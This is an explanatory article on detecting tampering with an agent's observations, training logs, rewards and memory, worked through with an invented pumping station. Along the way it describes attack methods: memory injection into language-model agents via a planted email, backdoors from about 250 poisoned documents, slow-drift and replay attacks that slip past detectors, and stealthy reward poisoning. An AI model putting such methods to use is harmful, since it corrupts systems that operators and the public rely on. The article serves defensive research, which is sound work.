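# Detecting adversarial manipulation of an agent's observations and training data

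## What an agent learns from and how its data can be altered

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on what it observes, observes the result, and acts again. Recommendation systems, warehouse robots and language models that read email and book travel are all agents. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, points out that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic. Detection means working out, from the data or the agent's behaviour, that someone has done so. Most of the tools come from older statistical work on quickly detecting changes in a stream of numbers and from security research on how attackers fool machine-learning models.

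### The loop

The standard model of an agent's situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. At each step, the environment is in a state *s*, which describes it completely at that moment. The agent can't see *s* directly and instead receives an observation *x* with probability O(*x* | *s*). The agent's policy, usually a neural network in current systems, turns *x* into probabilities over the available actions. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. The process then repeats. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor between 0 and 1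 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Language-model agents run a longer version of the same loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides it into eight stages, from parsing the request through retrieval, planning and tool choice to reading the tool's result and reflecting on it. For these agents, a web page or a database reply is an observation, just as a camera frame is for a robot. The sequence of these inputs is the agent's observation stream.

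An observation attack alters what a running agent receives, *x*, without changing the true state of its surroundings, *s*. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a version in which the adversary intercepts sensor data before the policy runs and changes the compromised agents' observations within fixed bounds. The paper measures an attack's stealth by how well the agents' reward holds up while safety gets worse, so monitoring reward alone may miss these attacks.

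In an invented example simple enough to compute with, an agent controls the pump that empties a storm-water basin. Every minute it reads a water-level sensor and sets the pump's speed. The sensor's readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The agent's reward drops sharply when the basin overflows and slightly with each unit of electricity the pump uses. Every Sunday night, the operator retrains the policy on the agent's own log of 10,080 rows, each with a reading, a pump setting and a reward.

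Suppose an attacker subtracts 20 cm from every reading. The basin looks emptier than it is, so the agent pumps too little and the water rises. When the attacker stops, the next reading is correct and the pump speeds up. A street may already have flooded, but the policy is unchanged, and the attack would be over if nothing else happened.

### What outlasts the attack

The false readings are also now in the log. If the attack ran for two days, it accounts for 2,880 of the week's rows, or 29% of the data the policy will learn from on Sunday. In those rows, overflows follow readings that look harmless. A policy that learns from them will tend to pump too hard at moderate levels, even after the sensor is back to normal, until later retraining corrects it.

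An agent's training stream is the data its parameters are learned from, including the agent's own logged experience. Data poisoning is the alteration or addition of records in that stream. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes such training-time attacks from deployment-time attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. A backdoor attack needs both kinds of access, because poisoned records plant a hidden behaviour in the policy and a particular later input, the trigger, activates it. NIST's distinction is clear for a model that is trained once and then stays fixed, but less clear for an agent that retrains on its own log, since an altered observation becomes an altered training record without further effort from the attacker.

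*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues for more agents that keep learning after deployment, but concedes that most reinforcement-learning systems do not. Its main counter-example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. A new version is released every one and a half to two hours, trained on which suggestions users accepted or ignored. At an even rate, that is 25 to 33 million requests between versions, far more than anyone could read, and every user contributes to the training data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube logs each recommendation with its probability under the current policy, trains the next policy from those logs, and tests it on a small share of live traffic before a wider launch. The probabilities are used to correct for the old policy making some recommendations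 more often than others, so they need as much protection as the click data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the general pattern in practice as learning during a deployment, then learning offline from the log before the next one. The station's weekly cycle follows this pattern more slowly.

Behdin and colleagues argue for continued learning on the basis of performance. Cursor Tab's online learning cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%, and Lyft's ride-matching, which also learns online, brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. These gains are good reasons to keep an agent learning, but they will probably also make the training stream a more attractive target.

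The remaining route for an attacker is the agent's stored memory. Many language-model agents save text or records from one task and retrieve them in a later one, with no change to the model's weights. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) write the state of a deployed agent as a pair (θ, M), where θ is the model's weights and M is whatever persists outside them, such as memories and skills. After each task, an update rule computes a new pair from the old one and the history so far. That history contains every observation, so a false observation can affect θ, M or both.

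A single message can cause a lasting change in M. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) warns that one adversarial write can influence an agent for a long time, and *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how far that influence extends into later tasks. *MemoryDojo* gives the example of an email that misstates where a user prefers to send invoices. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice. In the experiments, the attacker adds text to one tool result, once. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks, retrieving from memory before each task and writing to it afterwards. Across five memory systems, plain attack text changed behaviour in the attacker's favour on 8% to 21% of later tasks. Text that the researchers had tuned to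 each memory system did so on 9% to 46%.

In sequences of up to 60 mixed tasks, the effect faded in four of the five systems as more sessions passed after the single exposure. In the fifth, Letta, it held at around 15% of tasks even more than 30 sessions later. When the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, Letta's rate dropped to zero and no system's rate exceeded 5.3%. Altered memory can therefore last long after the attack, but how long depends heavily on how the memory store selects what to keep and what to retrieve.

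### Scores, thresholds and delay

A detector turns data into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. At the pumping station the score could be the gap between the sensor's reading and the level that the operator expects from the inflow and the pump's recent settings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that this expectation is exact and that the sensor noise is independent from minute to minute and follows the normal bell curve. An attack that shifts readings by 20 cm would then trip any sensible threshold at once. A shift of 2 cm is harder, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal:

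| Alarm when the gap exceeds | False alarms with no attack | Average delay for a 2 cm shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | about 4 a day | 6 minutes |
| 4 cm | 1 in 11 days | 44 minutes |
| 5 cm | 1 in 3.3 years | 12 hours |

A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no attack, and a miss is an attack that raises no alarm. The detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. In a stream of data, whether a late alarm counts as a miss often depends on a deadline. For example, if an agent is retrained on Sunday, an alarm on Monday comes too late to keep false rows out of the retraining, although the operator can still go back to last week's policy.

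Because nobody knows in advance when an attack will begin, statisticians use the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, rather than the probability of a false alarm, which has no clear meaning over an open-ended stream. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial on the field, defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of that time. Statisticians usually measure detection delay by its average for the worst possible starting time, according to the review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). The aim is to keep the delay short while keeping the mean time to a false alarm above a level the operator can accept.

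How short the delay can get depends on how different the altered data look from the genuine ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)],

the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes each sample than Q does. The unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

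The divergence between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a fair one is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats. That is very little evidence per toss, which fits the intuition that a few dozen tosses would not settle which coin is being tossed.

A bound due to Lorden turns this into a minimum delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to the moment when a language model starts making things up, and explains it in terms of accumulated evidence. After the change, each observation supplies D nats of evidence on average. A detector that may raise only one false alarm in N observations has to collect ln N nats before it stops, so its average delay cannot be much below ln N / D. This limit becomes exact as N grows. If someone replaces a fair coin with the 60/40 one and the observer accepts one false alarm in 10,000 tosses, the minimum average delay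 is about 460 tosses.

For two normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. A 2 cm shift at the station therefore gives 2 nats a minute. With one false alarm in 11 days, the minimum detection delay is roughly 5 minutes, compared with 44 in the table. The simple threshold is slow because it uses each reading alone and ignores that successive readings fall on the same side of the expected level. Tests that add up small deviations, the best known being CUSUM (the cumulative sum test), eliminate most of the extra delay.

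A shift of 2 mm gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, the same as in the coin example, and raises the minimum detection time to about 8 hours. An error that small would hardly matter to a pump, and attackers usually have to give up some of the effect to make an attack harder to detect. How much they give up varies between systems. If the false readings follow exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, the divergence is zero, and no detector that uses only those readings can do better than guess.

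### What an alarm is good for

Much research on attacked agents aims to build agents that cope with altered data, usually by training the policy against simulated attacks of limited size until it performs tolerably under them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list detection as another family of defences alongside that kind of training. Detection is useful even when the policy is robust. A robust policy at the station might keep the basin from overflowing while the readings are 5 cm off, but the operator would not know that anyone was tampering with the sensor, the attacker could try 50 cm next, and the false rows would still go into the log.

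An alarm lets people act. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, covers plants much like the invented station. It advises operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, keep a record of a known good state so they can tell when to restore from a backup, log the AI's decisions for later forensic work, and include attacks on the AI in their incident plans. These steps help only if someone notices that something is wrong. The guidance contains no measurements of how much damage an alarm prevents, but its reasoning seems sound for a controller that acts every minute. It also warns that when AI is in direct control, trouble can escalate before operators notice.

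False alarms can also cause distraction, needless downtime and further human error, according to CISA, which asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events. At the station's 4 cm threshold, one false alarm every 11 days makes about 33 a year. If a real attack comes once in ten years, the staff will respond to about 330 false alarms for each real one, and by the last of them they would probably no longer hurry to the basin.

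### A world that changes anyway

All the figures above depend on the operator knowing what normal data look like. Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why what counts as normal changes for a deployed agent. Its own actions affect what it encounters next. Its surroundings also change independently, with the seasons or as hardware ages. People revise its goals, and situations arise that no training set contained. The station would go through all four within a few years: a new pumping pattern changes how silt settles, autumn is wetter than summer, the utility decides to save electricity, and a storm breaks the record.

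The NSA guidance calls the resulting loss of accuracy natural and expected, and tells operators to update their models regularly. A change in the process that generates the data is called concept drift. A detector can confuse drift with an attack, since both make current data differ from past data. If an operator keeps the old baseline, the detector will raise false alarms every wet autumn. Regularly refitting the baseline to recent data reduces false alarms, but also teaches the detector to accept whatever an attacker has been feeding in. The NSA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That seems right for attackers who want quick results, but one who lowers the station's readings by a millimetre a day will reach 20 cm in under seven months, and an ageing sensor's readings might change at the same rate.

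## Describing the attacker

A detector that catches a sudden 20 cm error may miss a drift of a millimetre a day, so a detection rate means little unless the attacker is specified. An attack model states the defender's assumptions about what the attacker can access, how much they can change and when, what they know, and what they want to achieve. Researchers look for the most damaging attack the model allows and test the detector against it, so even good results don't show how the detector would handle attacks outside the model.

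NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities include control of the training data, a deployed model's inputs, the model's parameters and its source code. Threat models for data tampering normally exclude control of parameters and code, because an attacker who can rewrite the agent's policy doesn't need to falsify sensor readings.

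NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system and possibly its defences, while black-box attackers know almost nothing and can at most send queries. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. The worst case seems the right default for a detector, because published manuals or departing staff can reveal its threshold, and a threshold that works only while it is secret can then stop working without anyone noticing.

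An attacker's timing and purpose both matter. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate attacks that push an agent towards any wrong action from attacks that steer it towards a chosen harmful policy. They built a small grid world in which the best and worst routes pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who makes the agent choose wrongly at every step keeps it off both routes. The most harmful attacker may therefore leave many observations unaltered, and a detector that needs a long run of altered observations could have little evidence of the attack.

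### Altered observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal model of an observation attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends the ordinary model by giving each true state *s* a set B(*s*) of observations that the attacker may show in its place. In each step, the attacker picks an observation ν(*s*) from B(*s*), and the agent draws its action *a* from π(*a* | ν(*s*)). The environment then moves to *s′* with probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which depends on the true state, not the false observation. If the basin at the pumping station holds 180 cm of water and the agent reads 160 cm, the agent sets the pump for 160 cm, but the next water level depends on the actual 180 cm.

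Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects what happens next only if it changes the agent's action. A change to the environment, such as a partly blocked pipe, affects what happens next whatever the agent does.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst attacker satisfies

V(*s*) = min over *x* in B(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) Σₛ′ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)],

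where R is the reward and γ the discount factor. The false observation *x* appears only inside the policy. The minimum is what separates this model from ordinary sensor noise, in which fixed probabilities determine the error and nobody chooses the worst one.

The attacker's choices must be limited to a set B(*s*) of states it can show the agent when the true state is *s*. Without a limit the problem is trivial, because the attacker could always show the same state and the agent would learn nothing about the true one. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting B(*s*) to states near *s*, such as those within the sensor's measurement error. Even a small set can allow great damage. In their three-state example, an attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the reward of the policy that would be optimal without an attacker to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward.

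They also prove that the loss in value is at most α times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at *s* and at any observation in B(*s*), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward in total, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities differ by less than about 1%. It gives a good reason to train policies that respond smoothly to their inputs, but it is a weak guarantee for most policies in use.

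The analysis also assumes that ν never changes, so the same true state always produces the same false observation. The attacker who lowers the readings by a millimetre a day breaks this assumption, because a level of 180 cm would produce different readings in March and June. Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who change over time to later work, and results for fixed attackers provide little evidence about those who change slowly.

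### Altered records

Attacks on training data require a different attacker model because the attacker chooses which records to change. Each record is a transition (*s*, *a*, *s′*, *r*), consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions in one episode. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning by when the attacker acts.

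Trajectory-level poisoning happens while the data are being collected. The attacker can alter any number of steps within an episode, and each alteration can affect the steps after it. Counting altered steps would understate the damage, so the budget is set in whole trajectories, and the attacker may add, delete or alter up to *r* of them.

In transition-level poisoning, the attacker changes the data after it has been collected, so altering one stored transition does not affect the ones that follow. The attacker can add, delete or alter up to *r* transitions in total.

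The same *r* represents very different amounts of tampering under the two definitions. Suppose the station's operator splits the weekly log at midnight into seven trajectories of 1,440 rows. The two-day sensor attack from the earlier example has *r* = 2 in trajectories and *r* = 2,880 in transitions. A defence that tolerates two altered trajectories covers the whole attack, while one that tolerates two altered transitions covers two minutes of it. Even counting trajectories slightly understates the attack's effect here, because an attack on Tuesday evening changes the water level at which Wednesday begins.

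The timing of the attack also affects the evidence it leaves. If an attacker falsifies a reading during collection, the log holds the false reading and a true record of how the pump responded. An attacker who edits the log on Saturday night can look back over the week and choose the most influential rows, but the edited rows may no longer fit their neighbours.

### Altered rewards

In reward poisoning, the attacker changes only the reward, the number that measures how well the agent did. Schott and colleagues leave this attack out of their survey of robustness in use because a finished policy no longer needs rewards, but an agent that retrains every week still needs them.

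Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards*, worked out when such an attack requires little change to the rewards. Their attacker watches each step, sees the true reward *r* and passes the learner a false one, *r̂*, to make it follow a target policy. They measure the total absolute change, Σ|*r* − *r̂*|, over all steps of all T episodes. They call a task attackable if this total grows more slowly than T while the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

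Solving an optimization problem shows whether a task is attackable. The problem is to find false rewards that leave the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged and make every alternative worse by some margin ε. If the largest achievable ε is positive, the task is attackable, because the attacker needs to tamper only when the learner deviates from the target policy, which a competent learner does less and less often. If it is zero or negative, forcing the target policy takes an amount of tampering that grows in proportion to T, even when the learner has no special defence.

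The proof covers tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features. In an experiment, the researchers learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. For each task, they used 100 approximations that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The test therefore predicted outcomes well for the approximations, but the theory gives no guarantees about the original tasks.

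Operators know their own reward formula, so they can run the test before an attacker does. They can also use the pattern of false rewards to decide where to look for an attack. In an attackable task, these rewards are mainly for actions that the attacker wants the agent to abandon, and most come early, while the agent is still exploring. For attackers who have to learn the task as they go, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove, under further conditions, an attack cost of order T^(3/4) over T episodes. Under that bound, the average cost per episode halves each time the number of episodes grows sixteenfold, so a detector that starts after learning has settled would receive mostly genuine rewards.

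### What the budget counts

Every attacker model above sets a budget, and the unit used to measure it can determine whether a defence looks strong. This is clearest for image-based agents, where for years most researchers limited the attacker by pixel distance, usually the largest change to any single pixel. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limit explains much of the apparent success of recent defences. Even when each pixel may change by as much as 15 of 255 brightness levels, which is a large setting, the attacks barely alter what an image means. In a driving simulator, for example, a pedestrian at a crossing is still recognisable under that much noise.

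Sun and colleagues compared attacks on one of the strongest defended agents in Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, where an undefended agent scores 34 without attack. The defended agent still scored about 29 under the pixel-limited attacks, but its score fell to 10.6 when they replaced the pixel limit with a requirement that the images look realistic. These realistic images were also closer to the true ones on a standard measure of structural similarity, scoring 0.99 or above, where 1 means identical, against 0.59 to 0.75 for the noisy images at the large setting. The defence's strength against noise did not extend to false observations in general.

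Fractions and counts of records can also mislead. In experiments with language models of several sizes, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 is 0.000025%. Testing a screening method at 1% contamination, or ten million documents, therefore shows little about whether it would catch that attack. A count is usually the better way to state the attacker's limit when the attacker has to write or upload each record, while a fraction makes more sense when the attacker controls a fixed share of the sources, such as one sensor in ten.

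Researchers measure attacks on rewards in at least three units. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) sets the fraction of time steps at which the agent receives a false reward. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives separate bounds for the number of false rewards and for their total size. Taking 100 points from each of ten rows removes 1,000 points in total, as does taking 0.1 points from each of 10,000 rows, but a check for outliers would find the large changes at once and probably miss the small ones. A detector's report should therefore give both the number of false rewards and their total size.

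In industrial plants, attackers can also be described by the number of sensors they control. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) found that attempts to hide an attack from a detector worked less well as this number fell. This measure has a practical advantage over pixel distance, because an operator can change it by putting a second sensor on a separate cable.

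Some researchers limit how statistically detectable the attack can be, for example by setting a maximum KL divergence between false and genuine readings. They can then work out how much harm an attacker can do while staying hidden, but the limit doesn't specify what access the attacker has.

### An attack model for the pumping station

*Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that a hacking group attacked several Texas water utilities in April 2024 and made a tank overflow. It also reports that utilities keep many incidents quiet to protect their reputation. Sensors are a likely entry point because they often stand in remote, exposed places and send their readings by radio (*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Securing Water Distribution Systems*, 2020).

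The invented station's basin has an area of 500 m², and in an ordinary storm the water peaks 15 cm below the brim. The reward formula deducts 100 points for each minute of overflow and 1 point for each kilowatt-hour used. The attacker wants either to flood the street or to make the next policy waste electricity. They know the policy, the reward formula, the detector and its thresholds, and may act at any time. They can't change the policy's code, the flow meters, the controller's own copy of the log, a depth gauge painted on the basin wall or the power company's meter. These are the trusted references, the measurements and data that the defender assumes the attacker can't alter.

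| Access point | Attacker's budget | Evidence | Alarm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor's signal | Any number of readings, each up to 20 cm off | Water balance, wall gauge | Before an overflow, or by Sunday for smaller errors |
| Stored log | 100 of the week's 10,080 rows | Controller's copy, balance between neighbouring rows | Before Sunday's retraining |
| Reward calculation | 1,000 points a week in total | Recalculated reward, power company's meter | Before Sunday's retraining |

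An attacker with access to the cable could send any sensor value. The 20 cm limit is a guess that an engineer who visits every shift would probably notice a larger error. An error under 15 cm won't flood the street in an ordinary storm, but it still corrupts the log, so the sensor's row has two deadlines.

The water balance is the main check on the sensor. Albustami and Taha give it as

*h*(*k* + 1) = *h*(*k*) + (Δ*t*/A)(inflow − outflow),

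where *h* is the level, Δ*t* the time step and A the area of the tank. If the reading suddenly drops by 20 cm, 100 m³ of water has apparently vanished within a minute, and the flow meters would show no such outflow. The balance is much less useful against the slow attacker, whose millimetre a day corresponds to half a cubic metre, well within the error of ordinary flow meters over a day's pumping.

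The painted gauge fills that gap. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors, including human senses. A worker who reads the gauge to the nearest centimetre once a week would find a discrepancy of about 2 cm after three weeks, long before the error could cause a flood. The readings wouldn't show whether an attacker or an ageing sensor caused the discrepancy.

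The 100-row limit for the log assumes that the database lets staff correct that many entries a week before a supervisor has to approve more. The operator can detect changes with hardly any statistics by comparing the stored log with the controller's copy row by row. The two should match except for recorded corrections, so any other difference is a problem.

The attacker's reward budget is enough to hide ten minutes of overflow. The operator can check for this by recalculating the reward in every row from the level and the electricity used, then comparing it with the recorded reward. That check fails if the attacker has also falsified the station's electricity readings, which leaves the weekly total on the power company's meter as the only evidence.

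The list of things the attacker can't change is the most fragile part of the model. If one maintenance laptop can reach the sensor, the flow meters and the controller's copy, an attacker who takes over the laptop can make all three consistent with a false level, and only the gauge on the wall will still show the true one.

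## Monitoring observations while the agent runs

A monitor usually predicts each observation before it arrives, then scores how much the observation the agent receives differs from the prediction. Because single observations are noisy, the monitor adds up the scores over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The operator sets this threshold beforehand, using runs believed to be free of tampering. The station's water balance can supply the predictions.

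### Making the prediction

At the station, the prediction is simple arithmetic on the flow meter readings. Nobody can write such a formula for a video game or a walking robot, so researchers train a neural network on clean recordings to predict the next observation from recent observations and actions. The inputs include actions because the agent causes much of what it observes. A fall of 3 cm in a minute is normal with the pump at full speed but suspicious with the pump off, and a monitor that doesn't receive the pump's setting has to accept both.

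A monitor can also miss an attack if it starts each prediction from the previous reading. Suppose the station's monitor adds one minute's water balance to the last reading. If an attacker subtracts 20 cm from every reading, the first gap between prediction and reading is 20 cm. Later predictions start from false readings, so the gaps return to normal while the attack continues. An offset of 1 cm produces a single 1 cm gap, which sensor noise hides.

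The alternative is to start from a trusted level, such as a reading from the gauge on the wall, and update it from the flow meters alone. The gap then stays at its full size for as long as the attack lasts, but errors in the flow meters build up until someone reads the gauge again. The calculations below assume this second kind of prediction.

### Choosing what to compare

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) described an early detector that compares actions instead of images. They trained a network to predict each frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the agent's actions. The policy runs on both the received frame and the predicted one, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.1 and "down" 0.9 on the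 received frame, but 0.8 and 0.2 on the predicted frame, the score is 1.4 out of a possible 2. A slightly blurred prediction usually leads to the same action as the real frame, so many harmless prediction errors have little effect on the score.

Lin and colleagues used a million training frames for each of five games. They attacked half of the frames in each test run, changing each pixel by at most 0.3% of its range, or less than one of 255 brightness levels. Their detector did better than three others that examine one frame at a time, although they report the results only as curves. In Pong, detection improved as the frame predictor became more accurate. After an alarm, the agent could act on the predicted frame instead, and it kept much of its reward even when a large share of the frames were attacked.

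These attackers didn't know about the detector, and Lin and colleagues counted only attacks that changed the agent's action. Counting only those attacks is sensible if the aim is to protect the current game, but it excludes attacks that matter for an agent that retrains on its own log, because a false frame that doesn't change its action still becomes a training record.

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) compared each observation directly with a network's reconstruction of it. They trained the network to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of observations from simulated robots. Such a network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar sequences badly, so they scored the latest observation by its largest reconstruction error in any coordinate. When the score exceeds a threshold, a second network, the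 denoiser, estimates the true observation and passes that to the policy.

They tested five robots, each with two kinds of policy, under four attacks. In one of the best cases, an attack cut a walking robot's reward to 187, and the defence raised it to 4,772, about what the robot earned without an attack. Most recoveries were less complete. With the other kind of policy, the same robot under the same attack recovered to only 1,393, compared with about 4,000 without an attack. When there was no attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward. The detectors classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly, so up to 5% could raise false alarms, which at the station would mean up to 72 a day. A denoiser can handle that many because a false alarm only replaces a good reading with a decent estimate, but it is too many for an engineer who has to drive to the basin to check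 each one.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use no prediction of the next frame at all. Their score depends on how the policy responds to small changes in the frame it has just received. Let J(*s*) be the policy's loss on frame *s*, which is low when the policy strongly prefers its chosen action. The detector takes a small step η, based on the gradient of J, and computes

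L(*s*) = J(*s* + η) − J(*s*) − ∇J(*s*)·η.

The last two terms subtract a straight-line approximation of the loss, so L measures the loss's curvature. An attacker typically searches near the true frame for a false one that makes a wrong action look best. If the search ends at a local minimum of the sum of the attacker's loss and the distance from the true frame, the loss can't curve sharply downwards there, because another small step would then have improved the attack. Ordinary frames don't come from such a search, and their L was generally lower in the experiments.

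The operator records the mean and standard deviation of L on a clean run and flags frames whose L is too far from the mean. With false alarms on 1% of clean frames, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen detected at least 99% of frames altered by the simplest attack in seven Atari games. For two attacks that search for the smallest effective change, they detected 69% to 99%, depending on the game. The curvature argument applies to attackers who search in this way, but it gives no reason to expect the score to reveal a constant 20 cm offset.

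Other detectors score the prediction error itself. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) monitors the errors of a recurrent network that predicts a range of possible values. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a 2023 detector by Haider and colleagues that uses an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models. Each model draws several possible next states, given the current state and action, and the score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of them. Taking the nearest makes sense when an action can have several normal outcomes, such as a ball bouncing left or right, because none of them should raise an alarm.

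### What recent detectors use

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies mostly on prediction errors but focuses more on calibration. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines learned models of transition probabilities with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the ranking of held-out clean scores. Conformal methods can guarantee a false-alarm probability, but their standard form requires new clean scores to be interchangeable with the old ones, and successive readings from one agent generally don't meet this requirement.

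The broadest recent comparison is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026). It covers fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered observation scores higher than a clean one from the same point in a run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

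The researchers designed a detector that compares how probable each transition is forwards and backwards in time. It scored 0.958 and took about 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 0.917 and 222 microseconds for the 2023 ensemble. Performance did not drop when they removed the backward model. The simpler version was slightly more accurate on one measure and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so they recommend it instead.

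In the recommended detector, a small network predicts the change in state from the current state and action, and improbable observed changes get high scores. The detector compares each score with the mean and standard deviation at the same time step in clean runs, then averages the last 20 results. At a middle severity, averaging raised the AUROC of the original two-way design from 0.929 to 0.969, but it also increased the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Including the agent's actions raised AUROC by less, 0.010. The policies tested nearly always took the same action in the same state, so including actions may help more with less predictable agents.

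These results are for faults, not attacks. The main comparison used sensor noise, missing values, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. For the first three, Mittag and colleagues altered the recordings after the run, so the agent never acted on the false observations. In a real observation attack, the agent would act on them and its surroundings would change in response. Readings delayed by a few steps were much harder to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.68 in the two environments tested. Every delayed reading is genuine, which is also why replaying old data appeals to attackers who want to pass such tests.

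### Adding up small deviations

Averaging the last 20 scores can accumulate evidence, but someone has to choose the window length. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, in effect sets that length from the data.

Let *z*ₜ be the expected level minus the reading in minute *t*, measured in standard deviations, which at the station are centimetres. With no attack, *z*ₜ has mean 0. If an attacker subtracts δ from each reading, it has mean δ. For the normal curve, the logarithm of how much more probable *z*ₜ is with the attack than without it is

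δ*z*ₜ − δ²/2 = δ(*z*ₜ − δ/2).

Adding these terms from minute *j* to the present gives the evidence that an attack began in minute *j*. Since the operator doesn't know *j*, CUSUM uses whichever starting minute gives the largest total, or zero if every total is negative. It doesn't have to try each one. The largest total now is the largest total a minute ago plus the new term, or zero if that sum is negative. After division by δ, this becomes

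*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), with *k* = δ/2.

The alarm sounds when *G* reaches a threshold *h*. The slack *k* is the size a gap must exceed before it adds to the sum. With *k* = 0.5, gaps of 0.4, −0.9, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.2 cm give sums of 0, 0, 1.1, 1.9 and 1.6. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for independent readings and a shift of exactly δ, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay.

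A slack of 0.5 is the best choice for a shift of 1 cm. With a threshold of 10, the alarm sounds when the readings since the best starting minute are at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under such a shift than without one. An approximation due to David Siegmund gives the average time to an alarm, in minutes:

(e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ is the true shift minus the slack and *b* = *h* + 1.166.

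The 1.166 allows for the sum jumping past the threshold. With no attack, Δ = −0.5 and *b* = 11.166, so the formula gives about 141,300 minutes, or 98 days, between false alarms. For a 1 cm shift, Δ = 0.5 and the average delay is 10.17/0.5, or about 20 minutes. For a 0.25 cm shift, Δ = −0.25 and the average delay is about 2,070 minutes, or 35 hours.

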